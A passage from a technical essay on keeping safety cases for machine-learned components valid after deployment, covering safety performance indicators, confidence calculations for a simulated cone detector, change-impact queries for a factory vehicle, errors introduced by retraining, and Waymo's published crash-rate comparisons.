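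All other measures are ordinary performance indicators. Smooth cornering is one, because passengers value it but it may be unrelated to the crash rate. A camera's miss rate of 1% is also just a performance indicator until someone has worked out what rate is acceptable for that car, given its other sensors and conditions of use.

If an indicator's value crosses its threshold, the associated claim is false and the engineers have to correct the safety case. A claim can also be false while its indicator stays within bounds. Some violations cannot be detected from a single vehicle's data. If the safety case allows one incident of a certain kind per 100 million kilometres, engineers need the records of the whole fleet to tell whether an incident was the permitted one or part of a trend.

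Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators are meant to reveal problems earlier, for example through pedestrians that one sensor missed or fail-safes that activated unexpectedly. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. It highly recommends comparing predictions from the leading indicators with later data from the lagging ones, and recalibrating the leading indicators accordingly. Under the standard, developers also have to link indicator data to the system version that produced them and consider with every software update whether the indicators need updating too.

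### The argument for relying on indicators

A set of indicators is a safety measure that can itself fail, so Ratiu and colleagues write out the argument for relying on it. Their main claim is that the indicators keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. This claim depends on engineers defining enough suitable indicators, collecting and analysing violations in time, and responding adequately. They can respond by lowering the speed, reducing the area of operation, adding new training data or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet.

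Ratiu and colleagues then look for reasons why each part might be false. In an open environment, for example, there may be no sufficient set of indicators, and engineers may still be analysing one violation when the next causes an accident. To detect such failures, they propose monitors for the indicators, which they call meta-SPIs.

| Observation | Likely weakness |
|---|---|
| An accident happens, but no indicator lower in the argument has crossed its threshold | Missing early warnings |
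| An indicator crosses its threshold again before engineers have analysed the last violation | Analysis too slow |
| Engineers cannot find the cause of a violation | Too little diagnostic data |
| Violations continue after a repair or a restriction | Ineffective response |

The first of these works only after an accident. Another in their list is more useful for prevention because it compares indicators at different levels of the argument. If cars often make emergency stops at construction sites while the indicator for missed cones shows no violations, engineers know before anyone is hurt that the cone indicator does not cover the problem. Ratiu and colleagues call their work an initial step and still have to validate the meta-SPIs.

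### A traffic-cone detector in simulation

The safety case of Herd, Heinemann and colleagues contains a claim about the performance of a learned cone detector. In testing, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. Expressed as a subjective opinion, as in CUBICS, these counts give

*belief = 2,334 ÷ 2,442 = 0.9558*

*disbelief = 106 ÷ 2,442 = 0.0434*

*uncertainty = 2 ÷ 2,442 = 0.0008*

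The team then adds some uncertainty by hand, because the counts do not reflect doubts about the quality of the test data.

After that, the detector runs in the driving simulator CARLA. For each camera frame, a monitor calculates the fraction of cones within a set distance that the detector missed. A fraction of one half or more is a violation. After every ten frames, the monitor turns the numbers of good and bad frames into an opinion about the indicator. Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83 and no disbelief. Nine good frames and one bad one give a belief of 0.75 and a disbelief of 0.08. The uncertainty is 0.17 in both cases.

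The rule for updating the claim has two steps. The first, cumulative fusion, adds the window's evidence to the existing evidence. If both opinions use the same settings, this means adding their counts. The second, the refuting challenger, moves part of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the indicator, and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. A window without violations has zero disbelief, so the second step has no effect.

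Herd, Heinemann and colleagues deliberately depart from Bayesian updating here. They treat a violation as a safety-critical signal that calls for prompt action, and a lack of violations as weak evidence that accumulates slowly.

In one simulated run, the detector missed several cones, probably because something blocked its view. Belief in the claim fell at once and recovered slowly. By the end of the run, uncertainty and belief were both lower than at the start. In a run without violations, belief rose gradually as uncertainty shrank. A short night-time run produced too little evidence to remove all the uncertainty, and the team concludes that a more confident opinion would require more data.

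They suggest that fleet operators could use these opinions to decide when to restrict operation or involve a person, and that developers could use them to decide when to collect data and retrain. To avoid reacting to every dip, operators could act only when the loss of confidence persists for a set period.

### How far one bad frame lowers confidence

The table shows the effect of the penalty in the simplest version of the rule, where the share of belief that moves to disbelief equals the disbelief in the indicator. It applies this version to the opinion from testing, without the uncertainty added by hand, and compares the result with adding up the counts.

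| Violations in a window of ten frames | Belief after adding the counts | Belief after the full rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| 1 | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 95.4% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 15.9% |

One bad frame has the same effect as reclassifying about 195 of the detected cones as missed. Belief then returns to its former level only after around 4,400 further frames without a violation, which would take more than seven minutes at ten frames per second.

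Over longer periods, this caution can make belief fall even when the rate of violations is constant. Each window with one bad frame removes a twelfth of the accumulated belief, however much evidence there is, while a good frame always adds the same small amount. If one frame in every thousand is a violation, belief falls to about 59% after 10,000 frames and about 11% after 100,000. A safety manager who saw only the falling curve would think that the detector was deteriorating, when the car had only been driving for longer. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest discounting old evidence for indicators that update rarely. Discounting all old evidence would limit the problem, since recent good frames would count for more.

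When a claim has little evidence behind it, a window containing a violation can instead raise belief in the claim. The team says that violations cannot increase belief, but this is true only of the second step, which applies the penalty. Suppose a claim rests on two successes, with a belief of 50% and an uncertainty of 50%. A window with nine good frames and one bad one first raises belief to 79%, and the penalty then lowers it only to 72%. The amount of uncertainty the engineers add by hand at the start therefore determines whether the first violation lowers or raises confidence.

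### What the monitor counts as success

The simulator provides the position of every cone, so the monitor can detect every miss. A car on a real road doesn't have this information. If the monitor relied on the detector's own output instead, it would never find a miss, and confidence would rise without limit. Developers would need an independent source, such as another sensor, a reliable map of the site, or people who label a sample of images later. Each of these sources has errors, and the human labels would come too late for an immediate penalty.

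Even with perfect knowledge, the monitor counts a frame that contains no cones as a success. Ten windows on an empty motorway would raise belief in the claim based on two successes from 50% to 98%, although the detector had not been tested on a single cone. Leaving such frames out of the count would fix this. Confidence would then stay uncertain until the car had passed enough construction sites.

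The threshold of one half also needs a justification. A detector that misses four of ten cones in every frame never violates it, even though its recall is 60%. How often violations occur depends on how many cones are in range. If the detector misses cones independently, at the same rate as in testing, one frame in 23 is a violation when one cone is in range, and 36% of windows contain at least one violation. With ten cones in range, only about one frame in 31,000 is a violation. Confidence would therefore fall at a site with few cones and rise at a site with many, even if the detector stayed the same. A better threshold would be based on what the car needs, such as enough detected cones to find the edge of the closed lane in time.

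The units also differ, because the test counted cones and the monitor counts frames. Adding the two counts treats a frame with twenty cones as equivalent to one cone in the test set.

Finally, the method assumes that windows are independent. They do not overlap, but a car in a queue may face the same cones for minutes. If a lorry hides most of them for twenty frames, every frame is a violation, and the rule lowers belief from 95.6% to 15.9% after the first window and to under 3% after the second. With a clear view, the same repetition would raise confidence more than the evidence justifies. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues plan to model the dependence between windows. They also acknowledge that thresholds may need extensive tuning and that the method depends heavily on accurate operational data.

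### Forecasting a violation

By the time an indicator shows a violation, the car may already be among the cones. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, instead try to predict a violation a few seconds ahead. They forecast a metric of the whole system, because a component's error does not always endanger the vehicle. One of their two examples is an aircraft that follows the runway centreline by camera and must stay within 5 metres of it. The safety metric is

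*distance from the centreline − 5 metres*

A negative value means the aircraft is within the limit, and zero or more is a violation. A neural network receives recent values of this metric, recent outputs of the camera component, and a description of conditions such as time of day and cloud cover. It forecasts a range of values for each of the next three seconds, the minimum time a person needs to take over. The monitor can then warn if the upper end of the range, which is the worst plausible value, reaches zero.

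Sharifi and colleagues trained and tested four kinds of forecaster on 1,996 simulated taxi runs. The Temporal Fusion Transformer did best. The total error of its median forecast was about 1% of the metric's total size for distance, but 38% for the aircraft's heading. On a far smaller dataset from a lane-keeping car in another simulator, the four models had errors between 20% and 23%. The study still found the Temporal Fusion Transformer the most accurate at predicting imminent violations in both examples, with acceptable computing demands.

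The researchers trained the forecaster on the earlier part of each run and tested it on the last part, so these results describe forecasts within runs it had already partly seen. Splitting the runs by time guards against using the future to predict the past, but it does not show how well the forecaster would work at another airport or in conditions outside the simulations.

The forecaster also needs the aircraft's true distance from the centreline. In many runs, the camera component followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres to one side of the real one. Its own estimates would have suggested good tracking, so only an independent position could reveal the danger. Sharifi and colleagues calculate the true distance from satellite positions. If an aircraft can measure it that reliably in service, comparing it directly with the camera's estimate would catch this failure without a forecast.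 The forecast would still help with fast deviations, where three seconds of warning matter.

### Whether to put a number on confidence

An 87.6% belief in a safety claim can't be checked within seconds, as a forecast of the distance can. Researchers have long disagreed about whether to calculate such numbers at all.

One reason for expressing confidence as a number is that yes/no judgements cannot record gradual change. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues point out that an indicator in a purely qualitative argument can only refute a claim or leave it unchanged. Months of good service cannot strengthen the claim unless experts review it periodically. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, add that words are ambiguous. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Numbers can also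 help engineers decide where more evidence is worth gathering, especially where standards demand less rigour for less dangerous parts. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that numbers can mislead, as when managers before the Challenger disaster trusted quantitative risk estimates over engineers' concerns about seals in cold weather.

The most detailed criticism comes from two NASA researchers. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, the basis of a paper published in 2017, examined twelve techniques and found counterexamples to nine. They made small changes to the inventors' own examples, to avoid the reply that they had applied a technique wrongly. Two of the techniques gave these results:

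| Change | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about one of 21 hazards becomes strongly negative | 0.80 support for safety | 0.77 support for safety |
| Analysts then describe 19 of the hazards as one, with the same system and evidence | 0.77 support for safety | 0.08 support for safety |
| Confidence that the list of hazards is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.1% | 90.0% confidence in safety | 86.4% confidence in safety |

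In the first row, good evidence about twenty hazards masks bad evidence about the remaining one. The second row shows that the result can depend on an arbitrary grouping of hazards. In the third, an assessor with almost no trust in the hazard analysis would still be 86% confident that the system is safe.

Another counterexample uses subjective opinions in an argument about the safety of an airport X-ray scanner. Formal verification gives 95% belief in the software, but a failed test gives 95% disbelief. The technique combines these into 49% belief and 49% disbelief in the software, yet produces 90% belief in the scanner's safety. This is because it joins the software claim and a claim about a timer interlock with a logical "or", so belief in the interlock raises the result. Multiplying the two beliefs, as if safety required both, would give about 40%. Graydon and Holloway fear that engineers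 might use the high figure to justify not investigating the failed test.

The penalty in the cone detector's rule prevents this kind of masking within a single claim, because thousands of earlier successes cannot offset a bad window. The penalty does not determine how confidence in that claim should affect confidence in the safety of the whole car, where the choice between "and" and "or" matters again.

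Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that the proposed techniques work, though they do not reject the underlying probability theories. They argue that the burden of proof lies with those who propose a technique. One team had calibrated and tested its method on the same 31 master's students. Another had asked 21 safety experts whether its method would lead to more accurate assessments, and 13 agreed, but this measures opinion rather than accuracy. Graydon and Holloway would like to see whether different analysts get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system lead to similar results, and whether systems with low confidence have more accidents.

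The qualitative alternative is to record and resolve each defeater, which is a specific reason why a claim could be false. For example, the evidence may be too weak or may concern an earlier version of the software. The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) compares searching for defeaters to searching for hazards in a system. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a safety case is incomplete until the team has either refuted each defeater with evidence or accepted it as a residual doubt. New defeaters can appear after deployment, so the team also needs a way to decide which to investigate first.

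This method can also be superficial if people write down weak doubts just to dismiss them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore asks for the reasoning behind each doubt, the assumptions used to judge it and its possible impact. The reasoning matters most when someone dismisses a doubt, because it lets reviewers check that decision. The paper also warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence to create an illusion of rigour.

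Bloomfield and Rushby combine both approaches. Assessors first resolve the defeaters and check that the argument is logically sound, then calculate probabilities. The version released in March 2026 still treats the probabilities as secondary. On this view, most of the counterexamples never reach the calculation. If the evidence about one hazard is strongly negative, the claim about that hazard fails, and assessors have to correct the case before calculating. For the hazard list, the method multiplies confidence that the list is complete by confidence in the remaining evidence. If confidence in the remaining evidence is 90%, the result is 89.9% when confidence in the list's completeness is 99.9%, and 76.5% when it is 85%. Bloomfield and Rushby would reject the case if almost nobody trusted the list.

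Bloomfield and Rushby consider the regrouping of hazards contrived, because splitting one test campaign into ten should also lower confidence in each part. That is a fair answer for test campaigns, but it relies on assessors to lower their estimates correctly, which the formula does not enforce. They have also stopped recommending their own earlier method for general use. It multiplied confidence across all subclaims, whatever the structure of the argument, so ten subclaims at 95% gave only 60%. Their reply addresses the counterexamples but not the request for studies of repeatability and accidents.

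They also consider subjective opinions unsuited to their approach, since an argument that has passed the first two checks should contain no disbelief. This works at the time of approval, but evidence against a claim keeps arriving afterwards, and the cone detector's rule is there to process it. *Certus* (2025), a language for calculating confidence, falls between these two approaches. It represents defeaters as negative premises and, before each calculation, checks that the formulas treat them according to twelve rules.

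For the cone detector, the two approaches would be most useful for different tasks. A drop in confidence can help a fleet operator decide which of many claims to examine first. But no calculation would have revealed that the monitor counts empty frames as successes, because that error only raises confidence. An engineer who asks why the claim might be false can find the error by reading a few lines of the monitor's logic, record it as a defeater, and correct the count before deployment.

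## A factory vehicle: finding which evidence a planned change invalidates

A planned change can affect evidence anywhere in a safety case. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to search for that evidence. Its example, from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems and Siemens, is an automated guided vehicle, a driverless factory vehicle that brakes when a camera and a learned vision component detect an obstacle. Factories differ in corridor width, and vehicles differ in speed and computing power, so a safety case that is valid in one factory may not be valid in another.

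### From the safety case to a query

The method starts from the deployed system, its safety case, and the document or test result behind each piece of evidence, as the developers showed them to the certification authority. The safety case is a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, in which a main claim branches into smaller claims until each branch ends in evidence or an assumption. To analyse a change, engineers check whether the evidence and assumptions are still valid.

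They first turn each end point into a metric or a logical formula. For example, the safety case may claim that false alarms reduce performance but not safety. This is true only if nobody hits the vehicle from behind when it stops for an obstacle that does not exist. In simplified form, the formula is

*for every time t: if gap(t) ≥ B and false(t) and fused(t), then gap(t′) > 0 for every t′ from t to t + T*

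The engineers then give each part semantic tags, which are keywords for its subject, and store everything in a database.

| Part | Meaning | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| *gap(t)* | Distance between the vehicle and whoever follows it | distance, AGV, rear-agent |
| *B* | Longest braking distance of the follower | rear-agent, braking distance |
| *false(t)* | The network reports an object that does not exist | false positive, detection |
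| *fused(t)* | The combined sensor data indicate an object close ahead | fusion, detection |
| *T* | Longest braking time of the vehicle | AGV, braking time |

A new factory layout, a new regulation, an incident report or an indicator monitored in use can prompt a search. The engineers query the database for related tags, and the software highlights the affected evidence and recalculates its formulas with the new values.

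If all the evidence is still valid, the engineers update the stored parameters and close the task. If some of it is no longer valid, they try to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. Some changes require a new argument. Cheng and colleagues give the example of replacing object detection with semantic segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel and so fails in different ways.

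### A higher frame rate and a higher speed

Cheng and colleagues apply this to an increase in the frame rate, the number of images the detector processes per second. They conclude that the increase only shortens the vehicle's stopping distance, so it does not reduce safety.

Suppose the vehicle drives at 2 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and processes 10 images per second. (All figures for this vehicle are invented.) It needs 1 metre to brake and may travel another 0.2 metres before the next image shows the obstacle. At 20 images per second, the total falls from 1.2 to 1.1 metres. A query for "detection" returns the false-alarm formula, which still holds because the frame rate affects when the vehicle starts to brake, not how long it takes to stop. Under the method, the engineers can enter the new frame rate and close the task.

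Engineers still have to renew some evidence. If the network falsely reports an obstacle in one of every 100,000 images, doubling the frame rate doubles the rate of unnecessary stops, from about one every 2.8 hours to one every 1.4 hours. The formula covers each stop separately and does not limit how many there are. The engineers also have to check that the processor can keep up. If they prune the network to make it faster, they have to repeat the tests of the network. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the argument may have gaps and that engineers may need to redo some of the tests.

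Raising the speed to 3 metres per second has larger consequences. At 20 images per second, the vehicle then needs up to 2.4 metres to stop. If the safety case relies on tests with people up to 2 metres away, a formula stating that the tested distance covers the stopping distance becomes false. The engineers then have to either keep the old speed or collect images of people at 2.4 metres and beyond and measure recall again.

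### What the query cannot find

An engineer who searched only for "speed" would miss the false-alarm formula because its published tags do not include that word, although speed determines the braking distance and braking time in the formula. Linking related terms in the database would prevent this particular mistake.

Even if the engineer finds the formula, it may not reveal the problem, because a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose a heavy tow tractor follows at 2 metres per second and needs 4 metres to stop, including one second for its driver to react. The factory requires a gap of 4 metres, so the formula's first condition holds. If both vehicles speed up to 3 metres per second, the tractor needs 7.5 metres. The 4-metre gap no longer meets the condition, so the formula is true by default and the software still shows the evidence as valid. But if the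 vehicle brakes for a false alarm, the tractor will hit it.

The collision would happen about 0.9 seconds after the vehicle stopped, which is also outside the period the formula covers. Cheng and colleagues describe the formula as substantially simplified, and a fuller version could avoid both problems. The safety case would also need separate evidence that followers keep their full braking distance, because only that evidence would become false.

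Other assumptions may be missing from the safety case. If everyone in the first factory wore a high-visibility vest, the engineers may never have recorded that the network depends on the vests. No query can return this assumption when the vehicle moves to a factory that admits visitors in ordinary clothes. The measured recall also still meets its threshold, because the test set contains the same people in vests.

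A system can also pass a metric because the metric measures something other than the hazard. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe an example from software already in clinical use to support prostate cancer diagnosis. The original hazard analysis had missed that the software could correctly classify a case as positive but mark too little tissue on its map. Such a case would count as a success when measuring classification accuracy. The problem emerged during deployment and prompted a review of the hazard analysis.

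Later methods make the search more precise. *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) traces how changes in a pedestrian detector's possible inputs affect its datasets and performance requirements. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then determines whether each affected claim needs a proof, a simulation or a manual review. The "uncertain" category is useful for evidence that nobody can confidently mark as true or false.

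*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) reports that one existing method relies on people to remove search results that the change did not affect. They can correct a search that is too broad, but they never see the evidence it missed. Cârlan explains in a separate review that the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 and UL 4600 both base safety case updates on the impact analysis, so these omissions carry over into the safety case.

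### New errors after retraining

Retraining the vehicle's network replaces the component that the evidence describes, even if the factory and the rest of the vehicle stay the same. Suppose the engineers retrain the network and test the old and new versions on the same 1,000 images, each showing one person.

| Situation | Images | Found by the old network | Found by the new network | Newly missed | Newly found |
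|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking in the open | 600 | 575 | 590 | 3 | 18 |
| Carrying a load | 300 | 285 | 285 | 12 | 12 |
| Kneeling beside a machine | 100 | 90 | 80 | 13 | 3 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 955 | 28 | 33 |

Overall recall rises from 95% to 95.5%, so a formula that requires at least 95% is still true. But recall for kneeling people falls from 90% to 80%. Comparing results on identical images also helps rule out chance. Of the 16 kneeling people whose result changed, 13 went from detected to missed. If changes in either direction were equally likely, 13 or more would go that way only about 1% of the time.

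For people carrying loads, the two networks have the same recall, but the new one misses 12 people whom the old one found and finds 12 whom the old one missed. If the images represent actual use, this exchange alone does not make the detector more dangerous. It matters when other safeguards depend on where the old network failed, as a trained monitor does. For example, if the engineers lowered the speed limit in aisles where the old network often missed people, the lower limit might not apply where the new network misses them.

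Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured such losses, which they call negative flips, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The negative flip rate is

*images that the old network classifies correctly and the new one does not ÷ all images*

| Update | Old error rate | New error rate | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, trained again | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
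| Larger network | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% |
| Twice as many training images per category | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% |
| Twice as many categories | 19.30% | 23.65% | 8.05% |

The larger network corrected about 9.3% of all images but introduced errors in 4.9%, so it failed on 7% of the images that its predecessor had classified correctly. The first row shows that new errors can appear even when nobody intends to change anything. Training minimises the average error but does not determine which images the errors fall on, so two runs from different starting points can reach the same average with different mistakes. In the last row, the error rate is for images from the original categories. An engineer who teaches the factory vehicle's network to recognise new objects should therefore also retest it on the old ones.

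Yan and colleagues found that starting from the old network's weights did not eliminate the new errors. Adding a training penalty for departing from the old network's outputs, especially on images it had classified correctly, worked better. For the larger network, the penalty reduced the negative flip rate from 4.89% to about 2.9% but raised the error rate from 25.85% to at least 26.3%. Combining 16 networks lowered the negative flip rate to 1.64%, but a vehicle with limited computing power could hardly run that many.

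The network's uncertainty does not reliably identify the new errors. Yan and colleagues observed that these errors tended to have high uncertainty, but so did many other images. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that, in extreme cases, the new errors can occur on images that the network classifies with high confidence. The count of new errors also excludes losses of robustness. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes images that the new network still classifies correctly but without the old network's robustness to small alterations.

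The University of York paper *Transfer Assurance* reports that current practice would require a full assessment and a new safety case after retraining. It argues that the effort should be in proportion to the change. One way to do this would be to agree in advance which tests each new version must pass, as regulators already allow for some medical devices. The tests would have to include a situation-by-situation comparison.

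In Cheng and colleagues' database, each test result would need to include the version number of the network that produced it. After retraining, a query could return every result from the old version, including those that still meet their thresholds. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly calls for timestamps, links to earlier versions, and evidence comparing each version with the one before.

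### Component updates in AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building a machine-learned component and its safety case together. Its six stages cover safety case scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Paterson and colleagues, who developed it at the University of York, apply the deployment stage to every update as well as to the first release.

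In this stage, developers keep a log of deployment assumptions about the hardware, sensors, software libraries and expected inputs. They compare the actual platform with the log and must show that any differences don't violate the safety requirements. In Paterson and colleagues' worked example, a car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the network's weights less precisely, so the developers repeat the verification tests on that computer. For the factory vehicle, the log could include the assumption that everyone wears a high-visibility vest, but only if somebody had recognized it as an assumption.

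The example also shows why developers should recheck what a metric represents. The network must find a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it, report non-existent signs in fewer than 1% of images, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres. The developers combine these requirements into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

A retrained network could keep this score while missing more signs. If precision (the share of reported signs that are real) stays constant up to the highest recall, the score for one type of sign is precision multiplied by recall. A network with 96% recall and 94% precision then scores 0.90. A network with 92% recall and 98% precision gets the same score but finds too few signs. AMLAS requires developers to justify that the score satisfies all three requirements. They would have to renew this justification for the new network or test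 the three requirements separately.

AMLAS distinguishes online monitoring, which checks the component against its requirements during use, from offline monitoring, which checks whether the requirements are still suitable. The hazard in the prostate cancer software is the kind that offline monitoring addresses. Paterson and colleagues say it is still an open question how to develop monitoring that keeps requirements and verification evidence valid throughout a system's life.

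### Judging whether requirements are up to date

People have to judge whether a list of requirements still describes what a factory needs, because no formula can show it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) address such judgements in safety case templates that the consultancy Adelard produced for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Under one template, the requirements must be up to date. The suggested evidence includes the minutes of a review by qualified people who know the system and how it will be used, and a process for repeating the review.

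Bloomfield and colleagues give several reasons why requirements can become outdated. The developers may have misunderstood how people would use the system, or more autonomous vehicles may now share the space. The learned component may also perform better or worse than expected, which changes what the rest of the system has to do. For example, if the factory vehicle's network misses kneeling people, the requirements for its other sensors may have to be stricter.

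A separate template for changes after deployment covers whether the agreed changes are adequate, whether the developers implement and deploy them correctly, and whether the organisation can handle further changes. It also lists defeaters, such as changes too frequent for the process to capture, and possible responses to them. One response is to release an update to a few vehicles first, but engineers then have to ensure that the old and new versions interact safely. Bloomfield and colleagues also want developers to consider the risk of not updating, which may be greater if the current version has a critical flaw.

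Bloomfield and colleagues expect regression tests to show the same performance after retraining as before. The example of the kneeling workers shows that this requirement is too weak if developers apply it only to overall performance. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that testing may not remove all doubt about a retrained component, and they leave that doubt visible in the safety case.

Cheng and colleagues' database can store review minutes as evidence, and somebody sets their status to true or false by hand. The status may stay "true" long after the factory has changed. Reviewers could make this less likely by recording the facts behind their judgement, such as the types of vehicle on the floor and the hours when visitors are present. Each fact could have its own tags, so a query about forklifts would also return the review that assumed there were none. Scheduling the next review would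 help catch some of the changes that nobody reports.

### Evidence from practice

Cheng and colleagues built a research prototype and consider the method particularly suitable for early development, when the system's design still changes often. They report no trial in a working factory, and nobody appears to have published one since. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), from the German railway project safe.trAIn, announced an industrial evaluation of a related process and listed keeping the tests consistent with the safety case as an unsolved problem.

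AMLAS has been used more in practice, including on the prostate cancer software, a wildfire alert system and, in an independent application, a pedestrian emergency brake. Paterson and colleagues see these studies as some evidence that the method is applicable, and are still evaluating how well it works. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, publishes its own assurance objectives for autonomous systems. It likewise reported that several projects had applied its objectives, but it did not yet consider them "proven through use".

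Researchers could test a change-impact query on past changes whose effects engineers already know, without waiting for a new factory. They would run the query on the safety case as it stood before each change and measure how much of the affected evidence it misses.

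## Driverless taxis: crash rates across software updates and new cities

A company that runs driverless taxis can supplement its tests with its crash record on the road, because regulators require it to report crashes. After each software update or expansion to a new city, some of that record may no longer apply. Waymo, an American operator owned by Alphabet, is a good case to examine because it publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes.

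### The published comparison

Waymo's Safety Impact Data Hub, a public website, covers 271.3 million miles driven with nobody behind the wheel up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares Waymo's crash rates with a human benchmark, the estimated rate for people driving in the same areas, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | 95% range |
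|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The ranges in the last column are recalculated from the crash counts that the published figures imply, about 3, 183 and 80. They treat the benchmark as exact, and Waymo shows that chance variation in it hardly matters because people drive billions of miles in these cities. The top row has the widest range because it depends on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

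The pooled reduction also depends on where the fleet drives. Waymo's injury crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. A fleet with 80% of its miles in San Francisco and 20% in Los Angeles would have 88% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. With the shares reversed and each city's crash rates unchanged, the reduction would be 75%.

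Waymo calculated all these figures itself, using crash reports that operators must file under a standing order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. NHTSA can investigate inconsistencies in the reports. Waymo employees also wrote the journal papers behind the method, and those papers cover 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. Peer reviewers examined the papers but do not check each quarterly update. However, anyone can repeat the calculation from the published files, and Waymo credits two outside readers with prompting some of the corrections it made in 2024.

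The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to study liability claims. Their first study, over 3.8 million miles, found no bodily injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the second, over 25.3 million miles, found 92% fewer such claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for people driving the newest cars.

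*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, so it does not need mileage data from the companies. It cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often. But if one type of crash falls more steeply than the total, its share must shrink, and the paper reports that its evidence is consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. Front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48%, less than the total, so they make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the benchmark.

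### Adjusting the human benchmark

The benchmark is calculated from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the relevant counties, for passenger vehicles only and excluding freeways. The rates for both the driverless fleet and the benchmark count crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. A fleet operator records every crash of its own cars, whereas a count of crashes would include a collision between two human drivers only once, even though the mileage includes both cars. Across the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

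Two corrections then raise the benchmark. The first applies only to the injury figure and allows for the 32% of injury crashes that, by NHTSA's estimate, nobody reports to the police. The second allows for where the taxis drive. Riders tend to want trips in dense districts, which have more crashes per mile than the rest of the county. Waymo therefore divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and calculates

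*adjusted benchmark = sum over cells of (share of Waymo's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell)*

This is the same weighting by operational profile used for road-user detectors, but by place instead of weather. Waymo (2025) reports in the hub's release notes that, on data up to July 2024, the adjustment raised the benchmark by 18% for airbag crashes, 22% for police-reported crashes and 29% for injury crashes. If the 29% still applies, the corrections change the injury result for 2026 as follows.

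| Human benchmark for injury crashes | Per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| With both corrections | 3.77 | 82% |
| Without the location adjustment | 2.92 | 77% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
| Without either | 1.99 | 66% |

Both corrections are reasonable. Without them, the comparison would still show far fewer injury crashes for Waymo than for human drivers, but the exact percentage would change. The estimate of unreported crashes is national, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities.

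The adjustment accounts for where the cars drive but not for the time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages, so Waymo cannot match the hours. Quartz (2026) describes the comparison as being with human drivers on identical routes during the same timeframe, a stronger claim than these data support. The benchmark also includes the existing mix of drivers and cars, with drunk drivers and old vehicles among them. The comparison therefore tests whether replacing average driving with Waymo's reduces crashes, not whether the software drives better than a sober person in the same new car.

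A change in reporting rules can also make a comparison invalid. Until June 2025, operators had to report any crash with property damage. Since then, they must report a crash without injuries only if the damage exceeds $1,000, only one vehicle was involved, or the automated car struck something. The number of reports would have fallen even if the cars had driven as before. No statistics on human drivers use this combination of conditions, so Waymo stopped comparing crashes of all severities. It could keep comparing injury and airbag crashes because operators must still report all of them.

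### When nothing has happened yet

Waymo's website gives a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, because there were none. A standard calculation shows how much such a zero proves. If the probability of an event in one mile is *p*, and miles are independent, then

*P(no event in n miles) = (1 − p)ⁿ*

The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*, the result is

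*upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n*

Equivalently, a clean record rules out any rate at which one would have expected three or more events.

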